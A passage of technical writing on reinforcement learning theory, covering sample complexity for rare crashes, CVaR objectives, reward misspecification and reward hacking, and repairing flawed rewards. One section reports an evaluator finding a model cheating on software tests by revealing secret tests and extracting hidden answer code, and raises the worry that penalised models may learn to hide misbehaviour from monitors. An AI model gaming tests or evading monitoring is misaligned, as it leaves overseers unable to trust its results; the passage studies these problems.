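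*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an unresolved debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning. Some researchers hold that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, citing experiments in which training leaves pass@k at large k unchanged or lowers it. Pass@k can fall when the policy concentrates on one approach and drops others that occasionally worked. Other researchers report that trained models outperform their base models on complex tasks, though not on simple ones, and take this as evidence of new reasoning. According to the survey, training makes the model better at choosing among solutions on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the limit of the base model's ability.

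Foster and colleagues' step-by-step result suggests how both sides could be right. A proof that the base model completes once in a million attempts will rarely show up in a test with k = 64, or even k = 10,000. A learner that can reinforce one step at a time could still reach it, using steps the base model already took half the time. Whether the proof counts as a new ability or a better selection among old ones is then partly a matter of definition. Researchers were still publishing on the question in October 2026, in papers such as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). Earlier that year, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) had extended the question to agents.

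### Behaviour that the base model almost never shows

Foster and colleagues' argument depends only on the reward of a response and its probability under the base model. It therefore applies equally to useful and harmful responses, although they don't discuss harmful behaviour. Reinforcement learning can't easily reward either kind of response if the model never produces it.

Low coverage makes useful behaviour harder to reinforce. If a software agent almost never asks before it deletes a file, there are almost no instances of asking to reward. Developers can add demonstrations first, so that the agent asks often enough for rewards to reinforce it, much as a person's corrections help a robot arm. Low coverage also offers some protection against harmful behaviour. If a base model would carry out a certain attack once in a trillion responses, a training run of 100 million responses has about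 a 0.01 per cent chance of containing it.

The penalty for moving away from the base model adds a second limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. The attack, which the base model produces once in a trillion responses, would then still occur less than once in 40 million. This limit weakens quickly as β gets smaller. At β = 0.03 the factor is about 300 trillion, so the penalty no longer limits how likely the attack can become.

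Behaviour that never appears in a test may still be common enough for a model to learn during training. Suppose a tester samples 3,000 responses from the base model and finds no attack. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the attack rate is below one in a thousand. If the rate is one in a million, a training run of 100 million responses will include about a hundred attacks, and if the reward favours them, training will make them more frequent. Testers would need about three million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Sampling that many is expensive but possible, which makes coverage easier to check than Bellman completeness. However, testers can only check coverage for harmful behaviour that someone has thought of.

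There are two more reasons not to rely on low coverage. First, an attack made of 20 ordinary steps may be extremely rare as a whole even though each step is common, and a learner rewarded along the way can assemble it gradually. Second, real networks generalise. Rewarding a large language model for many small deceptions might well make a larger one more likely, even if the larger one never appeared in training. In the worst-case construction, by contrast, rewarding other responses does little to make the hidden one more likely unless the learner's weights already point almost exactly towards it.

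## Whether the objective in the theorem captures the harm that matters

Even with exact features and unlimited data, a learner optimizes only average reward, but a passenger cares how often the car crashes. A car following a provably near-optimal policy can still crash too often, because rare accidents have little effect on the average or because the reward doesn't measure good driving.

### Rare crashes in an average

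In the driving task, a car that crashes loses at most its whole return of 50 points. Suppose the best policy never crashes, and another policy drives just as well but crashes at the start of 1 per cent of episodes. The second policy scores 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points less on average, which is within ε = 0.5 of the best, so a learner may output it even after the 2.5 billion episodes given by the worst-case rate. At 25 seconds per episode, a car following this policy crashes about once every 42 minutes.

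To get down to one crash in a million episodes by accuracy alone, the designer needs ε = 0.00005, which is 10,000 times smaller. The number of episodes grows with 1/ε², so it increases by a factor of 100 million, to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, or about 200 billion years of driving.

Even these figures assume that every crash loses all 50 points, but a crashed car loses only the points it would have earned in the rest of the episode. A crash on the last step therefore doesn't reduce the score at all. A crash ten steps before the end reduces it by about 10 points, so a policy within 0.5 points of the best may crash at that point in 5 per cent of episodes.

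The best policy may crash too. If driving faster earns one more point per episode but causes an immediate crash in 1 per cent of episodes, the car on average gains about one point and loses half a point, so the best policy takes the risk. The designer can prevent this with a larger penalty. For one crash in a million episodes to lower the average return by half a point, the penalty has to be 500,000 points. But that makes the range of possible returns 10,000 times larger, and because the worst-case number of episodes depends on that range divided by ε, it again grows by a factor of 100 million.

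### What a rare event really requires

This worst-case factor is too pessimistic for crashes because it is based on the variance of a fair coin toss, and rare events have a much smaller variance. Estimating a probability p to within ε takes about p(1 − p)/ε² observations. With ε at one in a million, that is 250 billion observations for a fair coin but only a million for an event whose probability is also one in a million.

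Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound, stated in costs instead of rewards, of about √(SAH²Kc\*) + SAH², where c\* is the expected cost of the best policy. The bound is smaller when c\* is smaller. Suppose every step after a crash costs 1, all other steps cost nothing, and the best policy crashes at the start of one episode in a million. Then c\* is 0.00005, and reaching an average loss of 0.00005 takes about 500 billion episodes instead of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The term SAH² is unavoidable, so the count stays near 250 billion even if the best policy never crashes.

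*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) extends such "small-loss" bounds to some problems with too many states to enumerate. Its algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) proves that these algorithms satisfy a tighter bound, which depends on the variance. Both results require a distributional version of Bellman completeness, which is no easier to check than the ordinary version.

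The saving also depends on counting crashes separately from the rest of the return. If ordinary traffic makes the return vary by about two points between episodes, measuring a policy's average return to within 0.00005 takes about (2/0.00005)², or 1.6 billion, episodes. Counting crashes directly takes a few million episodes.

By the rule of three, a tester needs three million trials without a failure to show that a manoeuvre fails less than once in a million. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that no learner can do much better. Any learner needs at least about ln(1/(2δ))/q trials to distinguish a manoeuvre that never fails from one that fails with probability q, if it must be right with probability at least 1 − δ in either case. For q of one in a million and δ = 0.05, that is 2.3 million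 trials. A simulator can reduce the number by making rare causes of failure, such as burst tyres, more common and correcting for this afterwards, but only for causes that someone has thought of.

### The average over the worst outcomes

The designer can also change the objective. A policy with a value of 46 may collect 46 points in every episode, or 50 in 92 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes, distinguishes these cases. At τ = 0.1, the steady policy scores 46. The other scores 10, because its worst tenth consists of eight episodes with nothing for every two with 50 points. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, so both score 46.

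An equivalent formula is more useful for learning:

CVaR = the largest value, over all targets b, of b − (average shortfall below b)/τ.

The shortfall is b minus the return if the return is below b, and zero otherwise. For the second policy and b = 50, the average shortfall is 0.08 × 50 = 4, which gives 50 − 4/0.1 = 10 again.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) turns this formula into an optimistic algorithm related to UCBVI. The algorithm chooses a target before each episode and subtracts the reward from it after each step. It plans a policy to minimize the expected shortfall from the target, and the policy's action depends on the state and on how much of the target remains.

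For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that regret must be at least about √(SAK/τ) in the worst case. Their algorithm was guaranteed to match this bound only if returns are spread smoothly, with no gaps and no single return that has a positive probability. Crashes break that condition because many of them end with a return of exactly zero. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removes the condition with a short argument. A target of zero has no shortfall and scores zero, so the target the algorithm picks must have an estimated score of at least zero. Its estimated average shortfall is therefore at most τ. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of at most τ has a variance of at most τ, so n observations determine its average to within about √(τ/n). Dividing by τ, as the formula requires, gives an error of about 1/√(τn).

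The main term of the bound therefore gives SA/(τε²) episodes. The table applies this to the driving task without traffic lights, with an accuracy of half a point out of 50. The middle column assumes that a crash loses the whole return and that the policies don't differ in any other way.

| Worst fraction τ | Crash rate that costs half a point of CVaR | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 1 in 100 | 50 million |
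| 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 billion |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 500 billion |

Reaching the crash rate in the last row with the ordinary average would take 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes by the worst-case rate, so CVaR reduces the number by a factor of 10,000. The full reduction is not yet guaranteed because, as Chen points out, the smaller terms in the bound still grow with 1/τ and can dominate it. In the last row, they raise the guaranteed number to more than 10¹⁵ episodes.

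Choosing τ is also difficult. If even the best policy crashes at the start of one episode in 5,000, every policy has a CVaR of zero at τ = 0.0001, so the objective can't distinguish between them. CVaR also doesn't penalize some crashes. Once a car with a target of 40 points has collected 40, its shortfall is zero even if it crashes in the last few steps.

One remedy is to apply CVaR at every step to the rewards still to come. Mortensen and Talebi note that this controls risk throughout the episode but can be too cautious. It also takes more data. They prove that the number of samples must grow with 1/τ², so halving τ quadruples the number needed.

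As τ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome that has any probability. In general, no finite number of samples is enough to learn this objective, because a possible disaster can always be too rare to appear in them. The objective becomes learnable if the designer knows that no possible outcome has a probability below p_min. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives a lower bound of about SA/p_min samples for this case. With p_min at one in a million, that is 5 billion samples for the driving task.

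### A reward with a flaw

CVaR gives bad outcomes more weight, but the reward still determines which outcomes count as bad. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent with a faulty reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly to hit them. While doing this, it caught fire and crashed into other boats, according to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank.

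The agent had learned to do well on the reward it was given. The points for targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the learner towards the goal, but they had changed the optimal policy from racing to circling (DeepMind, 2020). Any algorithm with a PAC guarantee and a small enough ε would also have learned to circle in the lagoon. Designers can avoid this particular flaw with a "potential-based" shaping reward, which adds points for progress and subtracts the same number when the boat goes back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

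*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally models how such flaws arise. In the model, the designer's reward depends on what the designer wants but not on the details of the environment, so it doesn't close loopholes that the designer didn't know about.

Sample efficiency makes a flawed reward more harmful. Suppose a flaw lets a car earn two points more per episode than it could by driving properly. A learner guaranteed to score less than two points below the best policy must therefore exploit the flaw. Reaching that guarantee takes about 156 million episodes at the worst-case rate. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the data reaches it after about 16 million, which leaves the designer less time to notice the flaw.

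Choosing among finished answers has a similar effect. A language model can draw n answers and return the one that a learned reward model rates highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites results that the reward model rates this answer above a single random answer with probability n/(n + 1), while the possible loss in true quality grows in proportion to √n. Going from 4 answers to 100 raises the apparent win rate from 80 to 99 per cent and multiplies the possible loss by five. Randomising the choice limits the damage. In a mathematical model with bell-shaped rating errors, it keeps the average error of the chosen answer below a fixed limit however large n becomes, but the win rate also stops rising.

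Some errors in a reward are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines policy-gradient training, which makes answers more likely when they score above the current average. If the average is 0.6 and a worthless answer wrongly gets 0.4, training still makes that answer less likely, unless the learner fails to distinguish it from good ones. Harm comes mainly from bad behaviour that scores above the average, and a strong learner searches for high-scoring behaviour.

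### When the test has the same flaw

Testing can't fully make up for a wrong reward, because a test also needs a score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, of any public model it had tested with its usual setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

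| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. By the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. More test runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row is right, because that depends on what the tester wants to measure.

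METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show which part of the training led to the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the tasks may have contributed. In August 2026, it also reported that AI agents in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how they were scored.

A developer might respond by penalising any cheating that a monitor detects, but a model can avoid that penalty either by not cheating or by hiding the cheating better. METR considers it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade monitoring.

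### How much a wrong reward can cost

If the error in the reward is small everywhere, the loss is also small. Suppose the supplied reward differs from the true one by at most ζ at every step. Over H steps, it can overstate the value of the learner's chosen policy by up to Hζ and understate the value of the best policy by the same amount. The learner therefore loses at most 2Hζ on top of its ordinary learning error. With ζ = 0.01 and 50 steps, this bound is one point, which equals the average loss from an immediate crash in 2 per cent of episodes.

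Two recent papers study how this kind of error enters the bounds when a system learns its reward from feedback. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) analyses learners that are penalised for moving away from a reference policy, as language models often are in training. Its regret analysis splits the uncertainty about each reward into a part that depends on the data and a fixed part, ζ, for the error of the best available reward model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound with a similar division. For any learner, there is a true reward for which part of the loss is of the same order as the reward model's largest error, and additional ratings don't reduce that part.

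Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that real rewards are rarely accurate everywhere. Designers usually write a reward that works for the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. The paper calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a good measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, but in a traffic simulator, autonomous cars trained to maximise it blocked an on-ramp so that nobody else could join the motorway.

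Their bound on the damage uses the correlation r and the χ² divergence, which here measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the base policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The gains in proxy and true reward are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the proxy rises by 1 but χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward during training.

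Developers of language models normally use the KL divergence instead, and apply it to the choice of actions rather than to the states the policy visits. The KL divergence increases much less than χ² when the new policy often visits states that were rare under the base policy. If the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some state and the new policy spends a thousandth there, this adds about 1 to χ² but only 0.007 to the KL divergence over states. In tests on traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the states visited led to a higher true reward than penalising only changes in the actions.

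The weak point is the measurement of r. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it ignores an accident that occurs once in a million steps under the base policy. If people rate 10,000 steps from that policy, there is a 99 per cent chance that none contains the accident. The measured correlation is then 1, and the penalty disappears. The designers would have to see the accident to learn that they need the penalty, and that takes about a million steps.

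### Correcting the objective

If the reward is wrong, a designer can add constraints, such as a limit on the expected number of crashes, so that the car can no longer trade crashes for speed beyond that limit. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints. Constraints on rare harms also take many episodes to learn. A limit of one crash in a million episodes leaves a slack of at most one in a million, and with that slack the strict rate for constrained MDPs is about 6 × 10²⁴ episodes for the driving task.

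People can also correct the reward after seeing the behavior it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written reward and a reference policy, which may be mediocre. Its method then repeats four steps.

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It shows a person pairs of episodes, one from this policy and one from the reference policy, and asks which is better.
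3. It learns a correction to the original reward. Where the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method prefers to lower the score of the worse episode over raising the score of the better one.
4. It adds the correction to the original reward and starts again.

For a variant that explores more systematically, the average loss shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that an episode's total reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a person prefers the first of two episodes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−difference in reward)). If total rewards are at most 1 and two episodes differ by 0.01, the person picks the better one only 50.25 per cent of the time, so each answer contains very little information. With ten features and a known environment, the bound guarantees an average loss of 0.01 only after about 46 million comparisons, even ignoring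 its logarithmic factors. A person taking ten seconds for each comparison would need almost fifteen years without a break.

The practical version needs far fewer comparisons but has a different guarantee. Once its policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, if people compare every possible pair of episodes and never make a mistake. The repaired policy may still do as much damage as the reference policy, including crashing if the reference policy sometimes crashes.

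Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this version on simulated traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a small grid world. The original insulin reward prioritized the cost of treatment, and the policy trained on it sacrificed the patient's health. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four settings, and no competing method did better after the first round of comparisons. A computer generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people overlook a harm. A harm that occurs once in a million episodes would also be missing from nearly all the pairs being compared.

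The experimenters then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The results stayed as good or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulators, but the patient's results eventually got worse in the insulin simulator.
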